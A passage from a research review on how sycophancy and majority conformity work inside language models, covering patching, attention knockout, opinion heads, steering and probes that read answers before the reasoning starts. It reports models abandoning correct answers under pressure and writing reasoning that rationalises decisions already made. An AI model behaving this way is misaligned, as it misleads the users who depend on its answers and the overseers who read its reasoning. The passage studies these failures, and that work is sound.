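Soffer and colleagues found almost no benefit from one correct peer among seven. This conflicts with the finding that a single dissenter among six reduced Llama's switching rate from 78 to 20 per cent. The groups were similar in size, so size doesn't explain the difference. Part of it may come from the prompt's closing line, which says that all the peers agree. Adding a dissenter presumably also removes that line, which had a large effect by itself. Soffer's prompts had no such line because the peers gave only letters.

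### The layers where the influence arrives

Kumarappan and Mujoo then patched clean activations into the last position of the pressured run with three named peers. The peers' message had lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.764 on average.

| Patched layer | Probability recovered | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | about 0 | about 0% |
| 14 | 0.289 | 38% |
| 16 | 0.668 | 87% |
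| 18 and later | about 0.74 | about 97% |

The high recovery in late layers is little evidence by itself of where the majority changes the answer. The last layer's vector at this position completely determines the next token, so a patch there must fully restore the clean answer, regardless of how or where the majority had its effect. A patch at layer 25 also replaces everything the first 25 layers contributed at that position, so it cannot show that layer 25 itself played a role.

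The layer where patching starts to work is more informative. At layer 12, the model still gives the wrong answer after the last position receives a clean vector. The peers' message remains at earlier positions, and later attention layers can fetch it again. *Semantic Gravity Wells (2026)* gives this explanation for a similar result with instructions not to use a certain word, where patching had no effect up to layer 17. In the majority experiment, a clean vector is enough by layer 18, so later layers bring in little more of the majority's influence, and most of it must reach the last position between about layers 12 and 18. *Deneb-Vritra (2026)* found the same pattern on another task, where patching a position at any layer after the necessary information had reached it completed the repair.

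The model may work out its response to the majority before the result reaches the last position. For example, earlier layers could combine the three peers' answers at the position of the closing line, and attention could later copy the result to the last position. Patching only the last position would not detect this earlier step.

The rise may also look more abrupt than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that probabilities exaggerate changes near a threshold. The same internal change can add 1 percentage point or 40 to an answer's probability, depending on the starting point. They prefer to measure the difference between the two answers' scores before the softmax. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models (2023)* also found that the choice of measure can change which parts of a model seem important.

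The same rise between layers 14 and 18 appeared in Mistral-7B-Instruct on 358 questions and in Llama on 200 science and mathematics questions, which supports the location. In both models, restoring a layer's attention output recovered much of the gap at some of these layers, while restoring its MLP output recovered almost none of it. This is consistent with information arriving from earlier positions at these layers, since only attention can move information between positions in these models. MLPs at earlier positions could still play a role.

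Kumarappan and Mujoo also copied states between runs with and without a dissenter on 50 questions. Copying states at layers 14 to 18 from the run with three wrong peers into the run with a dissenter lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.842 to 0.595. Copying in the other direction raised it from 0.176 to 0.599. The dissenter therefore seems to work by changing what reaches the last position in these layers.

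A single insistent user also influenced Llama's answers mainly through layers 14 to 18 on 50 calculation-heavy questions, so the window isn't specific to majorities. These may be the layers where Llama collects any strong suggestion about which letter to give.

The experiment also does not test reasoning, because the prompt made the model answer with a letter immediately, without writing a chain of thought. The patches locate an effect within a single pass through the layers. When a model reasons first, the majority's influence could act at the final answer, at any of the words before it, or at both.

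### Does the effect come from pretraining?

Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining), which produces a base model. They then train it further to follow instructions, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer. Researchers often blame RLHF for sycophancy, because people tend to like replies that agree with them.

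Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base models with their instruction-trained versions in four families, using three forms of peer pressure and only questions that both versions answered confidently. The base model switched its answer at least as often as the instruction-trained version in 10 of the 12 comparisons. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-7B switched on 92 per cent of questions before instruction training and 37.9 per cent after it. Both exceptions were in the Mistral family, where the base model still switched on 58 and 96 per cent of questions.

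This is good evidence that the effect does not require RLHF, but weaker evidence that RLHF plays no part. The comparison covers all the later training, so one stage could increase switching while another reduces it by more.

The same output may also have different causes in base and instruction-trained models. A base model continues documents. If a document contains three arguments for A and says that everyone agrees on A, then A is a natural way to complete "The correct answer is (", and deference isn't needed to explain it. An instruction-trained model could do the same, or it could treat the peers as sources of evidence. A shared mechanism is plausible because the logit lens showed the wrong letter overtaking the correct one at similar layers in both versions. But the patching experiments that identified layers 14 to 18 used instruction-trained models, and patching the base models would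 be a better test of whether the mechanism is shared.

### Suppressed reasoning or a displaced letter?

Kumarappan and Mujoo also claim that pressure works by suppressing features of good reasoning rather than activating a special mechanism for sycophancy. Part of their evidence comes from probes trained on clean runs to identify the correct letter. Under pressure, the probes' accuracy at the last layer fell to 18.75 per cent when the peers appeared in the user's message and 1.5 per cent when they appeared in the model's own turns. Both figures are below chance, so the pressure had evidently replaced the correct letter with another. But these probes, like those of Joswin and colleagues, may only have learned to detect the letter the model was about to give.

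To test causation, they used a sparse autoencoder to split Llama's activations at layer 19 into features. On 50 questions, they took the 100 features that the peers' message had changed most and set them back to their average clean values. This lowered the probability of the peers' answer by 21.9 percentage points. Restoring only features that had become weaker lowered it by 15.6 points, while restoring only those that had become stronger lowered it by 2.3. From this difference, they concluded that the peers' message changes the answer mainly by suppressing features.

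However, the probability of the correct answer rose by only 3.5 points, and most of the probability that the peers' answer lost went to the two other wrong answers. In a second experiment, subtracting a multiple of the average difference between pressured and clean activations at layer 25 lowered the probability of the peers' answer by 32.5 points and raised that of the correct answer by 10.5. If the weakened features had contained the reasoning behind the correct answer, restoring them should have raised its probability more.

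The test may never have been able to recover the correct answer. An average over many questions cannot contain the particular reasons for choosing D on the Kant question, so even restoring these averages perfectly might only have made the model less certain of A. The failure to recover the correct answer therefore doesn't refute the suppression account, but weakening the peers' answer doesn't establish it either.

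Calling these features "reasoning" also overstates the evidence. They respond to ordinary humanities questions, and a language model labelled them by examining the texts that activated them most and least. Between four and eight of the 31 labelled features partly tracked the answer letter or the subject instead. Passing the activations through the autoencoder without changing any features lowered the probability of the peers' answer by 9.4 points, a drop that the figures above exclude. Restoring 100 randomly chosen features would show how much of the remaining effect any similar disturbance produces. The results so far show that some of the features weakened by the peers' message help keep the model from giving the peers' letter, but not that those features carry out reasoning.

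### Self-repair

Researchers often disable part of a model to see whether it matters, for instance by replacing its output with zeros or with its output on an unrelated prompt. This method, called ablation, can miss a real cause if later layers compensate for the disabled part, an effect researchers call self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a 7-billion-parameter model compensates for a disabled layer when completing factual sentences. When they disabled one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual to the original answer. Some late MLP layers normally lower the score of the model's top-ranked token, and they lowered it less when that token had lost support. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two changes together made up for about 70 per cent of the loss, so an ablation there would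 show only about 30 per cent of the disabled layer's direct contribution.

In one task, the small model GPT-2 is given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, and it has to supply "Mary". The model relies on three attention heads for much of this ability. But Gong, Lu and colleagues report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) that disabling all three reduced its preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Disabling the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant part while the model is intact. Researchers may therefore have to disable the main part before they can find its backup.

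"Repair" may be a misleading name, because the compensating parts need not detect any damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gradually weakened the neurons most responsible for true-or-false judgements in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured what each of 81 later components contributed to the verdict, and found that for most of them a straight line described it well:

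$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 when the main signal is intact, 0 when it is absent and −1 when it is reversed. "Own" is the part of the component's contribution that doesn't depend on that signal, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the component responds to it. For 52 of the components, $\gamma$ was negative, so they opposed the main signal even in the undamaged model. Weakening the signal also weakened their opposition, which looked like repair.

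Backup causes can therefore mislead experiments on attention heads as well as experiments on written reasoning. If a researcher disables the heads that bring in the peers' message and the model still answers A, another head may have brought in the same message. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models (2024)* also found that self-repair is usually incomplete, so disabling an important part should still have some effect. The MLP patches in Llama changed the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.02, so other parts would have to compensate unusually thoroughly to hide a large contribution from the MLPs. Replacing the whole vector at a position is safer than disabling one head, although later layers can still undo the change using information from other positions, as they did when Kumarappan and Mujoo patched layer 12.

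### Cutting attention to the peers

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) studied debates between three copies of the same model, using Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-9B on 2,400 questions about knowledge, values and safety. Each agent gave written reasoning with its answer. After answering alone, each agent read its own response and the other two, then answered again, for three rounds. The other two agents did not always agree, so an agent might face a majority of two or a single opponent.

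An agent may change its answer simply because it has had more time to work, so Batra and colleagues also had each agent reconsider the same questions alone, for the same number of rounds, without its peers' responses. Compared with this solo version, debate increased the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. Debate improved accuracy by only about one percentage point over a simple vote on the agents' first answers, and this gain was uncertain in Llama.

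Agreement after a debate is therefore poor evidence. Batra and colleagues calculated how many independent voters the three agents were worth, from the correlation $\rho$ between their being right:

$$n = \frac{3}{1 + 2\rho}$$

On questions where the agents had disagreed at first, they were together equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents working alone.

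To trace the peers' influence inside the model, Batra and colleagues used attention knockout. Attention layers give each earlier position a weight that determines how much information to take from it. Setting the score behind a weight to minus infinity makes the weight zero, so the later position can take nothing from the earlier one. They blocked the messages of disagreeing peers in this way, forced an answer without any new reasoning, and measured the log-odds $m$ of the peers' answer against the agent's previous one. The share of the influence that a block removes is

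$$\text{removed} = \frac{m_{\text{unblocked}} - m_{\text{blocked}}}{m_{\text{unblocked}} - m_{\text{filler}}}$$

where "filler" means replacing the peers' messages with neutral text of the same length. A share of 100 per cent means that the block works as well as deleting the messages.

Blocking every later position in every attention layer removed 132 per cent of the influence in Llama and 117 per cent in Gemma, which Batra and colleagues interpret as all of it. Blocking only the position that produces the answer removed at most about 20 to 30 per cent. Most of the influence therefore passes through positions between the peers' messages and the answer, and attention then carries it to the answer. This fits the suspicion that the patching window in Kumarappan and Mujoo's study marks the last stage of a longer route.

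In Qwen3.5-9B, the complete block removed only 80 per cent. In this hybrid model, 8 of the 32 layers use ordinary attention, and the other 24 carry a running summary of the text from each word to the next. The summary has no attention weights to block, so the peers' influence can travel through it. A separate patching test fits this explanation. When Batra and colleagues swapped the internal states at the words describing a peer's track record, a swap at layer 12 still had 24 per cent of the full effect in Qwen but only 3 per cent in Llama. Information was evidently still passing from those words to later positions in Qwen at that depth.

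The summary layers may normally contribute less than the remaining 20 per cent, since they could be compensating for the blocked attention, as in self-repair. But the result clearly suggests that attention alone can't account for a majority's influence in every model.

### Persuasion before the reasoning

Peers' reasoning persuaded the agents more than peers' final answers did. When Batra and colleagues showed Qwen only its peers' final answers, the log-odds moved towards those answers by 0.59. Showing only the reasoning, without the line that stated the final answer, moved them by 1.31. Reasoning therefore accounted for 69 per cent of the two effects combined in Qwen, and for 60 per cent in Gemma. Some of the effect of reasoning may come from passages where the peers had already given their answer before the final line.

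The source of a message also mattered. In all three models, a peer's stated track record on similar questions had more influence than whether the peer was described as a professor or an ordinary member of the public. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. This looks more like informational than normative conformity. Relabelling a peer's response as the agent's own, without changing its wording, shifted the log-odds towards that response by 0.75 to 1.30, which supports the suspicion about peers' words in a model's own turns.

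An agent's new reasoning often seems to come too late to have caused it to change its answer. Batra and colleagues took responses in which an agent had changed its answer, removed the reasoning it wrote in that round, and made it answer the same prompt immediately.

| Forced answer already matched the new one | After reading peers | Working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
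| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

A bias towards the peers' answers cannot easily explain these figures, because when agents went on to keep their old answer, the forced answer matched it 97 to 99 per cent of the time. Batra and colleagues conclude that the agent's reasoning often elaborates a decision already made, which would make it a post-hoc rationalisation.

One of their controls is hard to interpret. Inserting neutral filler before Qwen's forced answer left the gap between debate and solo work intact, but inserting Qwen's reasoning about a different question reduced it from 43 points to 4.6. They take this as evidence that reasoning-like text alone doesn't produce the gap. But much of the reduction came from the solo agents, whose forced answers matched their later ones 48 per cent of the time, up from 22.3 per cent, and it isn't clear why irrelevant reasoning would raise that rate.

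Persuasion and rationalisation are compatible here, because an agent can change its answer after treating its peers' arguments as evidence, then write its own argument that has no effect on the decision. But a matching forced answer doesn't show that the model would have given the same answer after different reasoning. And in roughly a third to a half of the debate cases, the new answer was not yet the model's first choice when it began to write.

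## The components that carry a single user's opinion

Patching a whole layer shows roughly where a majority's influence reaches the answer, but not which parts of the model carry it. Researchers have looked more closely at a simpler case, where one user states a wrong opinion or doubts a correct answer. They have traced much of the effect to individual attention heads, of which Llama-3.1-8B has 32 in each of its 32 layers. None of these experiments asked the model to reason before answering.

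### Separating the opinion from the choice of a letter

For a user's opinion to change a model's answer, information about it has to reach the position where the model answers, and the model has to select a letter. Patching between runs with and without the opinion can't easily separate these steps, because both differ between the runs. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, added a third kind of run in which only the letter changes.

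In one of their questions, the correct answer is (D) helium. The plain prompt contains only the question and its options, and the model answers D. The deceptive prompt adds the user's opinion, "I believe the answer is (B)", where B is hydrogen, and the model answers B. The label-swapped prompt contains no opinion but swaps the letters of helium and hydrogen, so B is now correct, and the model answers B. All three prompts end with the forced opening of the model's answer, "I believe the answer is (".

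The opinion and the label swap both change the answer from D to B, but only the opinion involves a user. A researcher can copy the plain run's activation at some layer into each of the other two runs. If this restores D in both, the layer may come after the model has selected its letter. If it restores D only in the run with the opinion, something from the opinion must already be at that position before the model selects its letter.

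Chen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on science, medicine and engineering questions from MMLU, keeping only those it still answered correctly when they swapped the labels or the texts of the options. At least one wrong opinion changed the model's answer on 32.8 per cent of these questions, and the rest of the analysis concerns those cases. They then patched the last position, one layer at a time. In the label-swapped run, patching had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17. In the run with the opinion, patching began to restore the original answer at about layer 12.

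The opinion therefore reaches the last position several layers before Llama selects a letter. The logit lens did not detect this early stage because all four letters stayed near chance until layer 16. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B showed the same order, although Gemma selected its letter only after layer 27 of 42.

### The heads that carry the opinion

Chen and colleagues next patched one head at a time. From layer 17 onwards, the heads that mattered in the run with the opinion also mattered in the label-swapped run (correlation 0.85). They call these answer retrieval heads. Before layer 17, a head's effects in the two runs were weakly correlated (0.26), and some heads had a clear effect only when there was an opinion. Probes could decode the user's letter from these opinion heads but could not reliably decode the correct letter.

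Restoring the outputs of four opinion heads reduced Llama's rate of sycophantic answers from 100 per cent to 13.5 per cent. The starting rate was 100 per cent because only cases with sycophantic answers were selected. The signal was more spread out in the other models. Restoring ten heads reduced the rate to 18.6 per cent in Mistral and 23.0 per cent in Gemma.

Removing a head is a cruder test, because the head may also have other functions. Setting a single opinion head's output to zero kept Llama from following the opinion on up to 44 per cent of the questions, and lowered its accuracy on plain prompts by at most 6 per cent. Removing a small set of heads eliminated most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy. Chen and colleagues ranked the heads by how well removing each one had worked, so this is probably the best result that removal can achieve.

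Several tests suggest that these heads do more than copy text. Copying was a possible explanation because the user's sentence and the model's forced opening use the same words, and language models have induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and repeat what followed it. But none of Llama's ten strongest opinion heads met both standard criteria for an induction head. When Chen and colleagues replaced the user's letter with a description that shared no words with the option, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen, eight of the ten strongest heads stayed the same. Eight of ten were also the same for free-form trivia questions without any letters, and for conversations in which the user proposed a wrong answer after the model had given the right one.

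The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's answer more than the answer itself. Chen and colleagues copied head outputs from one trivia question to an unrelated one and measured how much this raised the probability of the first question's wrong answer. Opinion heads raised it about a fifth as much as answer retrieval heads did. We would expect a pointer to have little effect, because the answer it points to isn't in the second question. However, the opinion heads are also earlier in the model, so there are more layers in which the second question could override their output.

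Seven of the ten strongest early heads in the instruction-trained model were also among the strongest in the base model. This fits Kumarappan and Mujoo's finding that deference to peers does not require RLHF. But these ten heads had more than twice the effect in the instruction-trained model that they had in the base model (0.116 against 0.051, where 1 is full restoration), while the late heads hardly changed. Later training may therefore strengthen a route that pretraining created. A stronger effect in these heads doesn't necessarily make the whole model more deferential, since training can also change how later layers respond.

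### When the user names no answer

Users can also change a model's answer without proposing another one. Chen and colleagues tested this by having the user say only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Only four of Llama's ten strongest early heads for this pushback were also among the ten strongest for a stated opinion, and the effects of all the early heads correlated at 0.27 between the two cases. Several heads that mattered only for the pushback encoded the model's original correct answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress that answer.

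They call this a distinct set of heads, which is slightly too strong. The layers before the selection contain 544 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.2 heads on average. These lists share four, which is far more than chance would predict, though much less than eight. The two kinds of pressure probably act partly through the same heads.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studied the same kind of pushback in two smaller models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models wrote free-form answers to questions about common misconceptions, and the user then expressed doubt. Probes on Gemma's residual stream were up to 99.6 per cent accurate at distinguishing replies that abandoned a correct answer from replies that kept it. That figure may be inflated, because the replies that gave in often opened with an apology, which a probe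 could learn to recognise.

Steering is a better test. Genadi and colleagues used the probes' directions to push activations in different parts of the model away from sycophancy, and compared this with pushes in random directions.

| Correct answers abandoned after pushback | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
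| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction, MLP layers | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Probes worked well on the attention heads, the MLP layers and the residual stream, but only steering the heads clearly outperformed a random push. In Llama, a random push accounts for about a third of the improvement. On exam questions, steering Llama's heads reduced the rate only from 63.9 to 58.8 per cent, and a prompt telling the model to stay truthful had about the same effect (58.3 per cent). *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes the probe direction's steering performance as limited, which seems fair for Gemma but a little harsh for Llama's heads on the original questions.

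The heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's doubt and to the model's own apology. If a model attends to its apology while it writes the new answer, the apology may help cause the reversal. Attention weights can't establish this, but researchers could test it by rewriting the apology.

Peers who disagree with a model may exert both kinds of pressure, because they name another answer and imply that the model's own is wrong. The pushback heads might also explain some of the changes that Qu and colleagues saw when peers said only that they were unsure.

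### Agreement, praise and truth

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether a model represents different forms of sycophancy separately. They compared agreement with a user's false claim, agreement with a true claim, and flattery, using simple arithmetic and factual questions that the model could answer correctly. For each behaviour, they computed a direction as the difference between the model's average activations with and without it. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10 (cosine about 0.99) and nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (0.07). The direction for flattery stayed nearly perpendicular to both.

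Adding the direction for false agreement made Qwen3-30B agree with false claims 16.6 percentage points more often, averaged over layers, and changed the other two behaviours by about 1 point at most. Vennemeyer and colleagues take this as evidence that the behaviours are causally separate. For true and false agreement, though, a single direction for agreeing with any claim could have produced the same results. The model already agreed with every true claim, so adding the false-agreement direction could not raise its rate of true agreement. It also almost never agreed with false claims, so that rate could barely fall when they steered against true agreement.

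A harder set of questions avoids part of this problem, because the unsteered model endorsed the user's misinformation in 49.8 per cent of its replies. On these questions, steering along the direction for false agreement changed false agreement 4.5 times as much as it changed any other behaviour. For true agreement, the ratio was 2.9. The two kinds of agreement are probably at least partly separate, but less cleanly than the first experiment suggests. Praise is more clearly separate, but it matters less for conformity because a model can follow its peers without flattering them.

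The two kinds of agreement differ in whether the claim is true, so the model may represent truth as well as agreement. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that sycophantic models internally represent the user's claim as wrong. In twelve open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, Pandey ranked attention heads by how much their outputs differed between prompts with a wrong opinion and prompts with a correct one. Pandey then ranked the heads again by comparing false statements with true ones, with no user involved. The two lists of top heads overlapped by 40 to 87 per cent.

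Setting the shared heads to zero in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 per cent, while accuracy in judging isolated facts stayed about the same (69 and 70 per cent). Removing Chen's opinion heads reduced sycophancy. If both results are right, the two groups of heads have different functions.

Chen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Both of Pandey's sycophancy prompts contain an opinion, so comparing them cancels out the general effect of an opinion. The remaining difference is whether the opinion is true, so the heads probably track truth. Chen's comparison of prompts with and without an opinion preserves that general effect. On this account, Pandey's heads reduce deference to false opinions, which is why removing them makes the model defer more often.

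The objection is about what to call the heads, and much of Pandey's argument holds despite it. A model could use a signal that a statement is false to register an error. But Gemma could still judge facts without these heads, so some other part of the model must be able to do so. A difference in head outputs is also not enough to show that the model "knows" it is wrong.

Pandey also examined agreement on contested opinions, which have no correct answer. Many of the same heads were involved, but their output direction was nearly perpendicular to the direction for factual correctness (absolute cosine below 0.14). Finding the same heads in two tasks therefore doesn't show that they carry the same information in both.

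### Early, middle and late layers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, locate sycophancy in late layers. They gave seven models of about 7 billion parameters MMLU questions along with a user's wrong opinion, and the models agreed with the user 63.7 per cent of the time on average. Using the logit lens, they found that Llama-3.1-8B's preferences with and without the opinion separated at layers 16 to 19. The overall probability distributions diverged sharply only in roughly the last quarter of the layers, and they interpret this divergence as a second, deeper stage.

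Their patching experiment adds little evidence about this timing, because they replaced activations at Llama's last layer. The other measurements in Llama models of similar size are fairly consistent with each other.

| Measurement | Layers |
|---|---|
| Patching starts to undo a user's opinion (Chen and colleagues) | from about 12 |
| Patching undoes the influence of three peers (Kumarappan and Mujoo) | 14 to 18 |
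| Logit lens preferences separate (Wang and colleagues) | 16 to 19 |
| Patching undoes a label swap (Chen and colleagues) | from 17 |

Kumarappan and Mujoo present their window as earlier than the one Wang and colleagues found, but much of the difference may come from the methods. The user's opinion can reach the last position in a form that patching detects but the logit lens cannot decode. In that case, the logit lens detects the opinion's effect only a few layers later, when the model selects a letter, and the effect becomes more visible as later layers raise that letter's score.

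Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, describe the selection step in more detail. They placed a persuasive passage before multiple-choice questions and found that a few heads accounted for most of its effect, the strongest being a single head in layer 17 of Llama-3. This head copies whichever option it attends to. Persuasion changes where it attends. The weight that a head at position $i$ gives to an earlier position $j$ is

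$$\alpha_{i,j} \propto \exp\!\left(r_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, r_j\right)$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the residual streams at the two positions and the matrix $W_{QK}$ determines which pairs match.

An opinion can redirect the head by changing either vector. Chen and colleagues found information about the opinion at the last position ($r_i$). Sun and colleagues found that earlier heads, which attend to keywords in the passage, change a feature at the positions of the options ($r_j$). Both routes could operate in the same model. Chen's patches covered only the last position, where the second route would show up only once the model began to select a letter. A researcher who tests only one route could easily mistake it for the whole mechanism.

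### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a complete search may not produce a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates.

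They also worked in the other direction, starting with two different XOR algorithms and searching the network for each. Both fitted perfectly, in that changing the internal states that supposedly represented an algorithm's intermediate steps changed the output exactly as changing those steps in the algorithm would.

Two circuits count as different here even if they differ by a single connection, so the 85 circuits aren't 85 unrelated mechanisms. Training the small networks on up to four tasks at once also reduced the number of explanations, and a language model has to do far more with its components than compute XOR. But larger networks had more explanations, and Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

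Chen's four heads may therefore be one of several sets that would restore most of Llama's answers. Patching them still works, so this may not matter to someone who only wants to reduce sycophancy. It matters more for the claim that these heads are the only mechanism. Méloux and colleagues suggest either accepting several explanations if each lets researchers predict and control the behaviour, or requiring more of an explanation, such as a causal reason for leaving out each excluded part.

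### Does a majority act through the same heads?

A majority could influence the answer through the opinion heads if earlier layers combine the peers' replies into a pointer to their shared answer. Kumarappan and Mujoo found that one insistent user and three peers affected Llama through the same layers, which is consistent with this. But their patches replaced the output of a whole layer or of all its attention heads at once, so they could not isolate individual heads. Some overlap in the later layers would also occur even if the peers' influence had arrived by a different route, because any influence on the answer has to pass through the selection step.

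There are reasons to expect models to handle peers' opinions differently from a single user's. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, models agreed with wrong opinions 13.6 per cent more often when the prompt said "I believe" than when it said "they believe". Prompts normally refer to peers as "they", yet three peers changed more of Llama's answers than one insistent user did, so their arguments or their agreement must have outweighed that effect. Peers can also disagree with each other, and experiments with a single opinion can't show how a model combines conflicting replies.

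An experiment could settle much of this by testing pressure from a single user and from a majority on the same model, with the same questions and wrong letters. One user, one peer, three peers or six peers would give only a letter, in messages of similar length and with the same chat role. In another version, one user would repeat the letter as often as the six peers do, since repetition alone might strengthen the signal. The experiment would use label swaps to exclude answer retrieval heads, identify the opinion heads from single-user runs on half of the questions, and patch those heads in majority runs on the other half. It would then identify heads from majority runs and patch them in single-user runs.

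A test that gives the user and the majority different wrong answers would be stronger than comparing lists of top heads, because several sets of heads may work equally well and the same head can carry different information. Suppose D is correct, the user says B and the majority says C. The researchers would copy the opinion heads' outputs from the user's run into the majority's run. If the heads have the same function in both runs, the answer should change from C to B. A change to D would show only that the patch had removed the majority's influence. Copying the outputs of other, equally active heads from the same layers would control for the general disturbance that patching causes.

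If the transplant works in both directions, and removing the heads weakens the user's and the majority's influence about equally, a shared route is the best explanation. If removing them stops only the user's influence, the majority has another route, perhaps through the positions of the options. The heads could also be shared without accounting for the effect of group size. Their output would then be much the same for one peer as for six, and another part of the model would have to represent the size of the group.

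The same heads could help test whether reasoning plays a role in the model's deference. Researchers could let the model write a chain of thought and disable the opinion heads either only while it writes or only when it gives its answer. If only the first prevents the switch to the majority's answer, the majority's influence through these heads must pass through the token positions of the reasoning, though not necessarily through its words.

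## Answers that can be read before the reasoning begins

In the debates that Batra and colleagues studied, agents that changed their answers would often have given the new answer without writing any reasoning. Several other groups have looked inside models for an answer before the reasoning begins, but their prompts contained plain questions or a single hint, not a majority's answer.

### Forecasts, leanings and commitments

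Suppose a model reads the Kant question with its peers' message, and a probe correctly predicts, before the model writes anything, that it will answer A. The probe may only have learned that the model tends to give in on hard philosophy questions, and the activations it uses to make the prediction may have no influence on the answer.

The activations may instead contain a leaning, which pushes the model towards A but could still be reversed by other reasoning. In that case, the reasoning may still determine the answer. Or they may contain a commitment, which is the only strictly pre-committed answer of the two, and the model would answer A even after writing a sound argument for D.

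A probe can't show whether the early state is a leaning or a commitment. To show a leaning, researchers have to change the early state and find that the answer changes. To show a commitment, they also have to supply reasoning that supports a different answer and find that the model keeps its original one.

### Yes-or-no answers before the first step

Cox and colleagues tested five instruction-trained models: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as a man at Iwo Jima speaking into his iPhone), whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a statement follows from clues about the order of some objects. Each prompt included four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:", after which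 the model reasoned and chose (A) or (B). The researchers randomised which letter meant yes, so the probe had to predict the answer's meaning rather than its letter.

The probe used the residual stream at the final colon. On 500 training questions, Cox and colleagues averaged the activations that preceded a yes and those that preceded a no, and took the difference:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

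They scored each of 500 new questions by the cosine between its activation and $w$. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a question the model later answers "yes" scores higher than one it answers "no". It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

They also changed the reasoning in 50 correct responses for each model and task. In one version, they replaced it with three dots. In the other, GPT-5 made small edits so that the reasoning implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the range across the five models.

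| Task | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | −10.4 to 11.8 | 2 to 14% | 52 to 78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99 to 1.00 | −1.4 to 2.6 | 0 to 2% | 10 to 38% |
| Sport | 0.81 to 0.96 | 7.4 to 11.2 | 10 to 52% | 16 to 54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | −0.2 to 24.2 | 0 to 20% | 18 to 40% |

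The early answer was hardest to read on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out those answers while they write. This is plausible, but larger gains from reasoning did not consistently go with less readable early answers. Reasoning raised average accuracy on the sport questions by 9.4 points, compared with 9.7 on logical deduction, yet the early answers on the sport questions were much easier to read. Within logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning and also had the most readable early answer. Some of the low probe scores may come from weaker models that were partly guessing, since no probe can predict a guess that depends on random sampling.

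A low AUC also doesn't show that the reasoning produced the answer. The probe's AUC for Qwen 2.5 3B on logical deduction was 0.69, yet replacing the model's reasoning with dots changed none of its 50 answers. The model could apparently work out the answer when it had to give one, a few words after the position the probe examined.

The experiment's most informative result came from the wrong reasoning. It overturned more than half of the early answers about anachronisms in every model, but at most 38 per cent of those about social acceptability, even though both were equally readable. An early answer can therefore be read with a nearly perfect AUC even when reasoning can easily reverse it. Cox and colleagues accept this and say the model holds the early answer "defeasibly", meaning that it is open to revision, so the word "pre-committed" in their title is too strong for the anachronisms.

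### Steering towards the other answer

To test whether the direction $w$ influences the answer as well as predicting it, Cox and colleagues steered the models along it. While a model wrote its reasoning and answer, they changed the activation at each new position, in the layer where the probe worked best, to

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha w$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards yes and a negative one towards no. Since $w$ is the difference between the two averages, an $\alpha$ of 1 would turn an average "no" activation into an average "yes" one. The strengths used ranged from 2 to 20, so even the weakest push was twice the difference between the averages.

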